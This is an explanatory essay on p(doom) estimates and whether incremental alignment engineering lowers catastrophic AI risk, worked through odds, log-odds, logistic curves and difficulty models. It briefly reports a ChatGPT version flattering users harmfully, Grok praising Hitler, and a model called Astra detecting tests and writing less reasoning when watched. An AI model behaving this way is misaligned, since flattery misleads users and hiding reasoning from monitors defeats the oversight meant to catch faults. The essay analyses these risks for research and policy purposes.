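# Estimates of catastrophic AI risk and whether incremental alignment engineering helps

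## What a risk estimate says and what it leaves open

People who study the dangers of advanced AI often sum up their view in one number, called p(doom), which is the probability that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent outcome about as bad. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risk. Much of the technical work meant to lower this probability is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Researchers disagree about how large p(doom) is and about whether steady improvements in alignment methods reduce it. A person's view of those improvements can't be reliably inferred from their p(doom) alone.

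The guess can easily be wrong. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates that his p(doom) was between 5% and 10% (*This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, 2026). Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The two numbers are close, but Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, while Casper would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

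Both positions are consistent, because the two men place the danger differently. Casper expects alignment to be solvable enough in practice. He points to embarrassing failures of 2025, such as a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a harmful degree and the Grok chatbot's praise of Hitler, and argues that researchers had understood the causes by the end of 2023. The companies had not applied what the field already knew. What worries Casper more is the power of the companies and countries that will own very capable AI, and an AI that obeys its owner more reliably does little about that. Hubinger worries about the systems themselves. As the Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*, he said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. If that is where the risk comes from, there is an obvious reason to do more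 alignment work. (Casper does not reject all safety engineering. He spends about half his time on technical safeguards, including ways to keep openly available models safe when someone tampers with them.)

### The outcome, the period and the condition

The two figures also measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Casper gave no date for his, and he doubts that surviving one particular decade would be much evidence about our safety afterwards.

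"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish risks by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population, but humanity can eventually recover from it. An existential risk is one from which humanity never regains its full potential, such as permanent disempowerment or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. On this wider definition, a future in which everyone is alive can still count as doom if it has permanently lost most of the value it could have had.

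One person's figure can therefore change a great deal with the question. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Hinton's figures are harder to reconcile. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also as putting the existential threat above 50%. Differences in outcome and period may explain some of the gap, but Hinton has also said that the figure above 50% is his own impression, and that he lowers it to 10–20% once he gives weight to other people's opinions.

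Then there is the condition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate p(doom), which usually means extinction within this century, from p(doom|TAI), where the bar reads "given". TAI is transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. If nearly all of the risk comes from such systems, then roughly

p(doom) = P(TAI arrives this century) × p(doom|TAI).

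Someone who thinks TAI has a 60% chance of arriving by a given date, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, should report a p(doom) of 30%. Someone else might agree about how dangerous TAI is but report 10%, because they think it has only a 20% chance of arriving by then.

An estimate can also be conditional on the methods developers use. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods and understanding. Their claim doesn't cover what would happen with much better methods. The essay *We're not ready* puts the probability of misaligned AI running the world, or something broadly similar, at 10–90% if developers build sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on something like today's trajectory.

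Published figures mix these different meanings and cover nearly the whole scale. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome.

### The work that an estimate already includes

Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20% is usually forecasting what will actually happen, including a lot of safety work. Companies will keep testing their models and fixing some of the problems they find, and governments may pass laws. The forecaster has made at least a vague guess about all this, and the 20% is the risk that remains.

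Some risk estimates explicitly assume that people will act to reduce the risk. In September 2026, the founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, reasoning that humanity would always find ways to intervene. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some optimistic forecasters are probably assuming governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology, so it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason against regulation. Similarly, a low p(doom) might rest on the expectation that thousands of people will work hard on alignment, in which case it is not a reason for them to stop.

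A survey can also measure how likely people think a catastrophe is if no one takes countermeasures. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely extinction or severe disempowerment was as a result of "unimpeded AI development" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). A person could answer 60% to that question and 15% to the ordinary one, which allows for countermeasures, without contradicting themselves.

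It helps to write down three risks, all for the same outcome and period:

- R₀ is the risk if alignment work stopped today.
- R₁ is the risk with the work that the person expects.
- R₂ is the risk with that work plus one more unit, say another research team for a year.

An ordinary p(doom) is R₁, the probability of catastrophe given the alignment work people expect to be done. If R₀ is the probability without that work and R₂ is the probability with one more unit of it, then R₀ − R₁ is the effect of all the expected work, and R₁ − R₂ is the marginal effect, or how much the extra unit raises the probability of a good outcome.

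Three hypothetical people could all report a p(doom) of 20% but disagree about whether more alignment work would help. The first thinks the risk would be 70% without further alignment work, and that one more team would lower it from 20% to 19.9%. The second agrees about the 70% but thinks the useful projects already have all the people they need, so another team would change nothing. The third thinks alignment work hardly matters, and that the risk would also be 20% without any more of it. Only the first has a reason to fund another team, and nobody could tell that from their p(doom) alone. Extra alignment work could even increase the risk, if it mostly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner or gain power over everyone else.

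Casper made much the same point to Shapira, saying that the probability of doom matters less than "the delta on that P that we think is possible to induce". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used such a difference to explain why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation multiplies the world's population by a change of a tenth of a percentage point, so it gives the same answer whether extinction was 5% likely or 95% likely. It is hard to know whether mathematicians can achieve that reduction.

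No amount of work can remove more risk than there is, so the largest possible reduction is 5 percentage points at a p(doom) of 5% and 95 points at 95%. If anything, this leaves more room for improvement when the risk is high. The level of risk also matters for other decisions, above all whether to build advanced AI. Shapira, whose own p(doom) is about 50%, told Casper that at 5–10% he would start to favour faster development, because he thinks nuclear war is at least that likely over the next century and a good AI might help to prevent it.

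### Incremental alignment engineering

Incremental alignment engineering is the gradual improvement of the methods that make AI systems behave as intended, without waiting for a theoretical breakthrough. It covers training, testing, oversight and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

A standard example from training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Growiec and Prettner describe this as gradually making unwanted outputs less frequent, and they think it will fail for transformative AI. Other examples are the two main checks that companies run on a new model. They watch how it behaves in test situations, and they read its chain of thought, the written log of reasoning it produces before answering. Both checks have weaknesses. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon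 Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. More realistic tests, or training that keeps the log informative, would be typical incremental improvements.

Alignment engineering can go well while a person's p(doom) stays high, and the reverse also happens. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Alex Turner puts his p(doom) at 25%, although he thinks technical alignment has gone extremely well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

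One alternative is to look for a better theory. The institute that Gowers advises, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, aims to give AI safety a firmer mathematical foundation. The case for theory is strongest for someone who doubts that today's methods will work on systems smarter than their makers. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, the chief scientist of the research nonprofit Resolution, argues that people can usually judge a present-day model's work and correct its mistakes, but that models beyond human level will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks the companies' plans might still work after that change, but sees no compelling evidence that they will. Resolution is pursuing research that others neglect. Theory and engineering overlap, since a theoretical result may become a better training method.

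Slowing AI development gives people more time to improve alignment methods but doesn't itself improve them. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats capability restraint as a separate factor from safety progress and risk evaluation. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, discuss alignment and slowing down as competing uses of the same money and effort. Tsimerman acknowledges that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term, and wants people working on both.

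### Odds, log-odds and bits

Percentages make it hard to compare improvements that start from very different levels of risk. The usual remedy is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If success means avoiding doom, a p(doom) of 80% is a 20% chance of success, and the odds of success are 20 to 80, or 1:4.

Each doubling of the odds of success is one bit. Starting from odds of 1:4, or a 20% chance of success, one bit gives 1:2, or 33%, and a second gives 1:1, or 50%. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. In base 2, it measures the odds in bits, with zero at even odds.

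| Chance of success | p(doom) | Odds of success | Log-odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1:99 | −6.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 1:4 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 4:1 | +2 |
| 99% | 1% | 99:1 | +6.6 |

An increase from 1% to 20% is smaller in percentage points than an increase from 20% to 50% (19 against 30), but more than twice as large in log-odds (4.6 bits against 2). Some models of alignment work, such as the logistic success curve, assume that each unit of work adds the same amount to the log-odds. Whether real work behaves like that is an empirical question.

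### From high risk to useless improvements

People often infer that if p(doom) is very high, small improvements in alignment are useless. Herd gives a version of this argument in *Seth Herd's Shortform* while trying to make sense of MIRI. He describes MIRI's leaders as thinking doom is about 99% likely and therefore trying to stop the development of human-level AI altogether. He writes that if alignment is very hard, we must shut development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, we should mainly work on alignment. A commenter replied that p(doom) is only one factor among many. Someone with a high p(doom) might still believe that the current way of building AI offers the best chance available and that governments would make things worse, while someone with a low p(doom) might want governments to end the race between companies to lower the risk further.

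The inference from a high risk estimate to the futility of small improvements is more persuasive when there is a deadline. Suppose that alignment would take 50 years at the present pace, and that lethally powerful AI will arrive in 5 to 15. Doubling the pace would still take 25 years, so only something like a tenfold speed-up would help. Someone who believes this has a high p(doom) and, on their own assumptions, is right to expect little from small improvements. But this conclusion assumes that a partly finished solution is useless when the deadline comes. Someone else might reach the same p(doom) because they expect companies to leave out cheap precautions that already work. On that view, a small improvement that companies would adopt could help a great deal.

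## How the effect of extra work depends on the starting odds

Another argument that small improvements are futile doesn't depend on a deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made it in MIRI's 2017 *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between Amber, an investor, and Coral, a computer-security expert. Amber has backed a company that wants to use drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, doesn't take seriously the possibility that people will trick the drones into handing over money, and Amber wants Coral to advise him. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

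Coral answers that hard work on a project like this multiplies its odds of success, rather than adding ten percentage points to its chances. Suppose the odds against success start at 1,000,000:1. If Topaz listened to a few tips, he might improve them by a factor of five, to 200,000:1. Rounded to a tenth of a percent, his chance of success would still be 0.0%. Coral would see more point in helping a project that started with a 15% chance, because someone might find a way to raise that to 30% or 80%.

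The drones represent advanced AI. Coral suggests that the same difficulty may arise in any complex system that must stay reliable while strong external or internal pressures push it into states its designers did not anticipate.

The rounding to 0.0% hides a gain of about four chances in a million. To reach Amber's 10%, Topaz would need odds about 110,000 times as good as the ones he started with, which is nearly 17 bits. Yet the same fivefold improvement that does so little for him would take a project from 15% to 47%. (Coral's two targets for the better project are very different amounts of progress. Getting from 15% to 30% takes 1.3 bits, and getting to 80% takes 4.5.)

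Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. This is good advice for an investor, who can back another company, but it is harder to apply to the survival of humanity, although people who despair of alignment can still work on slowing AI down. Anyone who dismisses a small improvement in alignment on these grounds should also dismiss the harm from a small act of recklessness. Later in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral remarks that a competitor might make Topaz rush, and that his chances could then fall tenfold, which would again be a change from 0.0% to 0.0%.

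### Counting in bits when the chance is near zero

By April 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity was in roughly Topaz's position. He worried that people would lose heart if doubling the chance of survival still left it near 0%. In "death with dignity", published on April Fools' Day but meant at least partly in earnest, he proposed that they try to help humanity die with more dignity, measured by the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival remains tiny. By this measure he could credit interpretability research, although he expected that at best it would let someone warn a company's managers, who would proceed anyway.

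Bits are convenient because they add up. Suppose the odds against survival are 1,000,000:1 and twenty projects would each contribute one bit. The first ten raise the chance of survival only to about 0.1%. After seventeen it is about 12%, and the last three raise it to 51%. The last three appear to do most of the good only because they are counted last. Removing any one of the twenty would lower the final chance to 34%.

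How much a project matters depends on what everyone else will do. The twentieth project adds 17 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the other nineteen go ahead, but only one in a million if none of them do. Since a p(doom) normally accounts for the work other people will do, someone who reports 99.9999% is saying that the other projects won't happen or won't work.

One reader objected that log-odds are a bad thing to maximise. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a fixed 0.5% chance. But the coin toss has worse average log-odds (about −8.3 bits against −7.6), so someone who maximised average log-odds would choose the lower chance of survival. Yudkowsky replied that the long-run goal is the probability itself, and that bits are a guide for the short term, when the probability is low and more opportunities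 to gain bits are likely to come. A sensible gambler similarly stakes only part of their money on each bet so that they can bet again.

### The formula and its slope

The formula for the logistic success curve is in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper is mainly about humanity's chances of a very good future, but it applies the same model to survival:

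p = 1 / (1 + e^−(B + αE))

Here p is the chance of success and E is the amount of work beyond what people already expect. B is the log-odds of success without that extra work. The control parameter, α, is how far one unit of work shifts the log-odds. (These are natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69.) Rearranging the formula gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(B + αE),

which means that every unit of work multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^α, whatever the odds were to begin with.

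The slope of the curve is the marginal effect of extra work, which Forethought calls movability. Differentiating the formula gives αp(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so a small amount of work changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Yudkowsky seems to have followed this reasoning, since he wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest when he thought survival was about 50% likely.

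The slope changes over a step as large as one bit, so it is better to calculate the gain directly.

| Chance of success before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 17% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 50% |

One bit raises the chance of success most when that chance starts at about 41%. The bit takes it to 59%, a step that covers the steepest part of the curve because it extends half a bit on each side of 50%.

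The same argument applies to confident optimists. If Yann LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, one bit of progress would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that it is 99.99%, one bit would lower it by about 0.01 points. On a logistic curve, both men have very little reason to pay for a bit of alignment progress. (An optimist does have more to fear from mistakes. Halving the odds of success costs a full percentage point at 99% and only half a point at 1%.)

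Most published estimates are much less extreme than these. One bit lowers p(doom) by 16.7 points from Shapira's 50%, and by 10.7 points from Turner's 25%. Even from 99%, the figure that Herd attributes to MIRI's leaders, it lowers p(doom) by about one point, which is about ten times the reduction that Gowers considered worth pursuing. For the reduction to be only 0.1 points, p(doom) would have to start at about 99.9% or 0.2%.

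But a bit measures results, and the curve doesn't show how much work it takes to get one. A bit of progress on alignment might be a poor use of effort at 50% if it takes a thousand researchers' careers, and an excellent one at 99% if a few people can produce it in a year.

### Christiano's derivation

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral says that success often follows a logistic curve, but the dialogue doesn't explain why. Paul Christiano gave a reason in his reply to the 2022 proposal. He disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but liked the idea of valuing actions by log-odds.

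Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research effort is above some threshold, T. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, so treat it as random, with a mean of μ and a spread of s. If it follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat fatter tails, then the chance that it exceeds the threshold is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ − T)/s).

The log-odds of success are (μ − T)/s. Each unit that more research adds to μ raises the log-odds by 1/s, whatever the threshold T is. In Forethought's formula, the threshold affects only B, while α depends on how much a unit of work improves the research and how unpredictable the quality is.

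Suppose s is 1 and two people disagree about how hard alignment is. The optimist thinks the threshold is 1 unit above the expected quality, which makes the chance of success 27%. The pessimist thinks it is 5 units above, which makes the chance 0.7%. A project that raises the expected quality by 0.69 units doubles the odds on both views, so the optimist's estimate rises to 42% and the pessimist's to 1.3%. They may therefore disagree about whether the project was worth the money even if they agree on how much it raised the expected quality.

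In a similar example, Christiano supposed that he put the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%. He then imagined a great advance on a problem they both thought important. Researchers would find a practical way to understand what an AI knows about the world, even when it represents the world in concepts alien to us, and the method would also suggest how to attack other problems. Christiano's estimate might then fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

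In percentage points, Christiano's change is ten times as large. As a share of the risk, the difference is larger still, because his estimate halves while Yudkowsky's falls by about 1%. In bits, the two are nearly equal. Christiano's odds of success rise from 4:1 to 9:1, or 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's rise from 1:99 to 2:98, or 1.0 bits. Christiano thought that people were mixing up two questions, how much a piece of work helps to solve the problem and how likely we are to be doomed anyway. He expected people with very different views of alignment to find the former much easier to agree on. (His example is partly about learning that the problem is easier than it seemed, which isn't the same as making the world safer.)

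Another participant in the discussion compared alignment to picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 is 3.3 bits of progress, because it rules out nine of the ten possibilities for that dial. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials and someone who thinks it has ten would agree on that progress, but the first would believe that 6.6 bits remain and the second that about 30 do.

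The comparison works well while success is unlikely, but less well once success becomes likely. Suppose there is time to try 100 combinations. With three dials, learning the first digit raises the chance of opening the lock from 10% to 100%, an infinite gain in log-odds. With ten dials, it raises the chance from one in a hundred million to one in ten million, a gain of 3.3 bits. The two people should therefore no longer give the same discovery the same value in bits.

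### Does each unit of work add the same amount?

Christiano's result also depends on the logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, the gain in log-odds is no longer constant. Suppose more research raises the expected quality by one standard deviation. If the expected quality started one standard deviation below the threshold, the chance of success goes from 16% to 50%, multiplying the odds by about 5. If it started three below, the chance goes from 0.1% to 2.3%, multiplying the odds by about 17. The pessimist still gains far fewer percentage points, but more bits. We can't easily tell which distribution is closer to the truth, because there will be only one research effort and we can't observe how good the others might have been.

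Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, and that different units of work on the same problem can shift the log-odds by very different amounts. The starting chance of success therefore doesn't by itself determine how much extra work helps. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should expect about the same gain in probability from one more small unit of work as someone who puts it at 50%, if the pessimist thinks α is 25 times as large. The higher estimate of α might be reasonable if, for example, the pessimist has found an important line of research that nobody is pursuing.

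The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a different curve. It is meant for problems such as fusion power or an unproved mathematical conjecture, where we don't know even roughly how much work a solution will take. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Using D units of resources solves it completely, and using any less achieves nothing. The only uncertainty is the size of D.

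In the simplest version, D lies somewhere between x and y and is log-uniform, which means that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The chance of success after spending z units is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If the range is 1 to 1,000 units, the chance of success is 33% after 10 units and 67% after 100. Doubling the work adds about 10 percentage points in either case, raising the chance to 43% or 77%. Measured in bits, these gains are 0.6 and 0.7, while a doubling that starts from a 10% chance adds nearly 1.2 bits.

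The contrast with the logistic curve is sharper for a single extra unit of work. A logistic curve has the same slope at 33% and 67%, because they are equally far from the middle. In Cotton-Barratt's model, one more unit after z units adds 1/(zw), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x. This comes to about 1.4 percentage points after 10 units, when the chance of success is 33%, and 0.14 points after 100, when it is 67%. The marginal effect falls tenfold because ten times as much work has already been done.

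These figures apply before the work begins. If we have done 10 units of work and can see that the problem is still unsolved, we can rule out every difficulty below 10, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. After 100 units without success, the next doubling has a 30% chance. This reasoning makes sense for a mathematical proof, which people can check, but it may be difficult to tell whether we have succeeded at alignment.

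Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that a solution exists. He told a commenter that if one might not exist, we should multiply the value of the work by the probability that it does. So two equally pessimistic people can expect very different results from extra work. The table assumes that 10 units of work will happen anyway and that someone is considering paying for 10 more.

| Belief about the difficulty | Chance with 10 units | Chance with 20 units | Gain in points |
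|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1,000 units | 33.3% | 43.4% | 10.0 |
| The same, but with a 90% chance that no solution exists | 3.3% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| Between 8 and 6,500 units | 3.3% | 13.7% | 10.3 |
| Between 100 and 100,000 units | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Two people could both give a 3.3% probability of success, one because they suspect alignment is impossible and the other because they think we have only just started to have a chance. Doubling the work is worth ten times as much to the second person as to the first. It is worth nothing to someone who is sure the problem needs at least 100 units of work, unless other people might later do the rest.

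In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that the upper limit on difficulty matters surprisingly little. In his formula, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the logarithm of y/z, the ratio of the greatest plausible difficulty to the work done so far. Raising that ratio from a hundred to a million reduces the value only to a third of what it was. The value can fall to almost nothing, however, if someone believes that a solution probably doesn't exist or that success isn't plausible at anything like the present level of work.

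*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses similar reasoning to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it, which is about what Cotton-Barratt's model gives for a range of 1 to 1,000. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Very few problems that people seriously consider working on seem to be that intractable.

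One exception is a problem that nobody knows how to attack. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this is roughly how Rob Bensinger describes MIRI's view of AI risk, since MIRI doesn't see a promising way to attack the core of the problem. Another commenter called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't be enough to make one and distribute it to billions of people.

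### Putting rough numbers on alignment

We don't have to start from complete ignorance about alignment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with earlier projects, using rough estimates that language models helped to produce. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took 3.3 to 3.7 million. Work on AI alignment and safety so far totals between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of about 10,000.

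Suppose the total work needed to solve alignment is log-uniformly distributed between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years. Each doubling of the field's total work would then add about 12 percentage points to the chance of success. If the field reaches 100,000 person-years before superintelligent AI arrives, it will have a 39% chance of success, and raising that by the 0.1 points Gowers had in mind would take nearly 600 more person-years. I would not rely on the exact figures, but extra work has a measurable effect even under this fairly pessimistic outlook.

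The calculation also assumes that all these person-years count towards the same goal. The essay contrasts the Apollo program, which a government could speed up with money and people, with problems that need a new way of thinking, where much of the existing work may lead nowhere. It argues that AI safety will probably be more like air or nuclear safety, in which engineers keep adding layers of precautions and fixing the gaps.

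We can use the logistic curve to infer negligible gains from near-certain doom only if α is about the same for pessimists as for everyone else. Someone who thinks present methods will never lead to a solution also expects little from incremental engineering, but the reason is that their α is close to zero. They could hold this view with a p(doom) of 99%, or with a p(doom) of 20% if they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

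## When the difficulty of alignment is unknown: bimodal distributions

One bit of alignment progress would lower Shapira's p(doom) from 50% to 33%, but only if the true chance of catastrophe is 50%. Someone might also estimate 50% because they can't tell whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible. If it is easy, we will probably avoid catastrophe without the extra bit, and if it is nearly impossible, the extra bit probably won't be enough. So two people can have the same p(doom), agree about how much a unit of work shifts the log-odds, and still disagree about whether the work is worth doing.

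A credence (a degree of belief) split in this way is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks. People who write about AI risk also use the word for outcomes, when they expect the future to be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and for the estimates of many people, when one group thinks doom very likely and another thinks it very unlikely.

None of these claims implies the others. If a coin toss decided whether humanity survived, the outcomes would be bimodal, but someone who knew the coin was fair would know the chance of survival exactly, and bending the coin slightly would improve that chance. Two camps of experts might also disagree completely while everyone in each camp felt sure of their own figure.

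When experts disagree, someone who trusts both camps can end up with a bimodal credence. Suppose a reader thinks LeCun and Yampolskiy are equally likely to be right, and takes their estimates of the risk to be 0.01% and 99.99% respectively. The reader's p(doom) is 50%, but one bit of progress would lower it by only about 0.0075 percentage points. For someone who is sure that the chance is 50%, the same progress would lower it by 16.7 points.

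### Outcomes with little in between

Some people argue for caution because they think outcomes are bimodal. If only two outcomes are possible and one is far better, we should choose the path most likely to lead to it. With a range of outcomes, a path that misses the best one may still lead to a good one, so it might be reasonable to prefer an easier path.

Suppose an alignment method has a 90% chance of working and further research could raise that to 95%. If failure means a worthless future, the research adds an expected 5% of the value of the best future. If failure means a future 70% as good as the best, it adds only 1.5%. On the bimodal view, wrongly rejecting a method that would have worked is a much smaller mistake than trusting one that fails, so developers should err towards rejecting methods. This assumes they have time to look for something better and that nobody less careful will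 go ahead in the meantime.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects a simplified story, common on LessWrong, in which someone builds an extremely powerful AI and then either everyone dies or something close to utopia follows, depending on whether researchers have solved alignment. The author expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise between many parties. Weaker AI systems will probably have changed the world, and made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else, and trading with AI systems may be easier than people suppose. The author also thinks alignment may well be relatively easy, but doubts that humanity will use it to pursue an ideal set of values.

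The author lists these reasons briefly and without probabilities, so they show how someone could reject the bimodal picture more than that it is wrong. If the author is right, though, partial success at alignment has partial value. The author therefore gives more priority to AI advisers that don't flatter their users and to the welfare of AI systems, partly because caring about their welfare signals that we want to cooperate with them. Even on this view, extinction either happens or it doesn't, and the rest of the argument here concerns the chance of avoiding it.

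### The hidden-difficulty model

Forethought illustrates a split credence with a campaign to get a bill through a city council. You might give the bill even odds because the council members are undecided and will use their own judgment. Or you might give it even odds because the mayor has taken a firm position that most members will follow, and you don't know what it is. Lobbying the members looks much more useful when they are undecided.

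To apply this to survival, we need a chance of survival that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Forethought imagines running many copies of present-day civilisation, with starting conditions that differ in ways almost nobody could notice, and asks what fraction would survive. Call that fraction p. Since nobody knows p, each of us has a distribution over its possible values, with mean m and variance Var(p). An ordinary p(doom) is 1 − m, so people with the same p(doom) can have different variances.

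On the logistic curve, one more small unit of work adds αp(1 − p) to the chance of success. To find the expected marginal effect, we average this over the possible values of p. If α is the same for all of them, we can take it outside the average, which the letter E stands for:

α × E[p(1 − p)] = α(E[p] − E[p²]).

The variance is E[p²] − m², so E[p²] is m² + Var(p). Substituting this in gives

expected marginal effect = α[m(1 − m) − Var(p)].

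If we knew that the chance p was exactly m, only the term m(1 − m) would remain. Any uncertainty about p reduces the expected effect. The variance is largest, at m(1 − m), for someone who is sure that p is either 0 or 1, so for that person the expected effect is zero.

Suppose someone splits their credence equally among success chances of 5%, 50% and 95%. Their p(doom) is 50%. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 in the middle case and 0.0475 in each of the others, so the average is 0.115, less than half the 0.25 for someone who is sure the chance is 50%. The formula gives the same result, since the variance is 0.135 and 0.25 − 0.135 = 0.115. The middle case accounts for about 72% of the expected effect, despite having only a third of the credence.

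For a larger step we have to average the gains directly. One bit adds 4.5 percentage points in the 5% case, 16.7 in the 50% case and 2.4 in the 95% case, for an average of 7.9 points.

Pessimistic estimates can be ambiguous in the same way. In its summary of the paper, Forethought notes that a 10% chance of a good outcome might mean that the outcome is open to influence, or that there is about a 90% chance that we are already doomed, and we will almost certainly be fine if we are not. The table compares three people who each have a p(doom) of 90%.

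| Belief about the chance of success | Expected p(1 − p) | Gain from one bit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| It is 10% | 0.09 | 8.2 |
| 80% credence that it is 0, 20% that it is 50% | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| 90% credence that it is 0, 10% that it is 100% | 0 | 0 |

The person in the middle row thinks we are very probably doomed whatever anyone does. All the value they see in extra work comes from the remaining fifth of their credence, but that value is still 3.3 points per bit, 33 times the reduction Gowers had in mind.

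### How large the penalty is

Forethought developed the model to study flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly great future, given that humanity survives. It wanted to know how much less promising it is to work on flourishing once we account for how little we know about the default chance of achieving it.

The Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped distribution with peaks at 0 and 1, is a standard way to represent near-total ignorance about a probability. A flat distribution would make a probability below 1 in 10,000 a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%, which Forethought considers overconfident. The Jeffreys prior makes it only about ten times less plausible. This prior has a variance of 0.125, which cuts the expected marginal effect exactly in half.

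Forethought's best guess about flourishing is less symmetrical, with most of the probability on a chance close to zero, perhaps 10% on a chance between 10% and 95%, and a little on a chance near 100%. Forethought tried several models of how civilisations might come to flourish, and a clear peak at each end required somewhat contrived assumptions. Knowing which civilisation we live in removes the differences between civilisations as a source of uncertainty, which tends to make the outcome look more settled. But our own civilisation is neither obviously wise nor obviously hopeless, and Forethought thinks this makes a middling chance somewhat more likely for us than for civilisations in general.

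With this best guess, the penalty for uncertainty is about 60%. The penalty for survival is smaller because we know more about survival. Nuclear near-misses are good evidence that it isn't guaranteed, and we can easily describe ways for humanity to survive, for example if technological progress mostly stalls. Forethought concludes that work on survival looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before, which implies a survival penalty of very roughly 20%.

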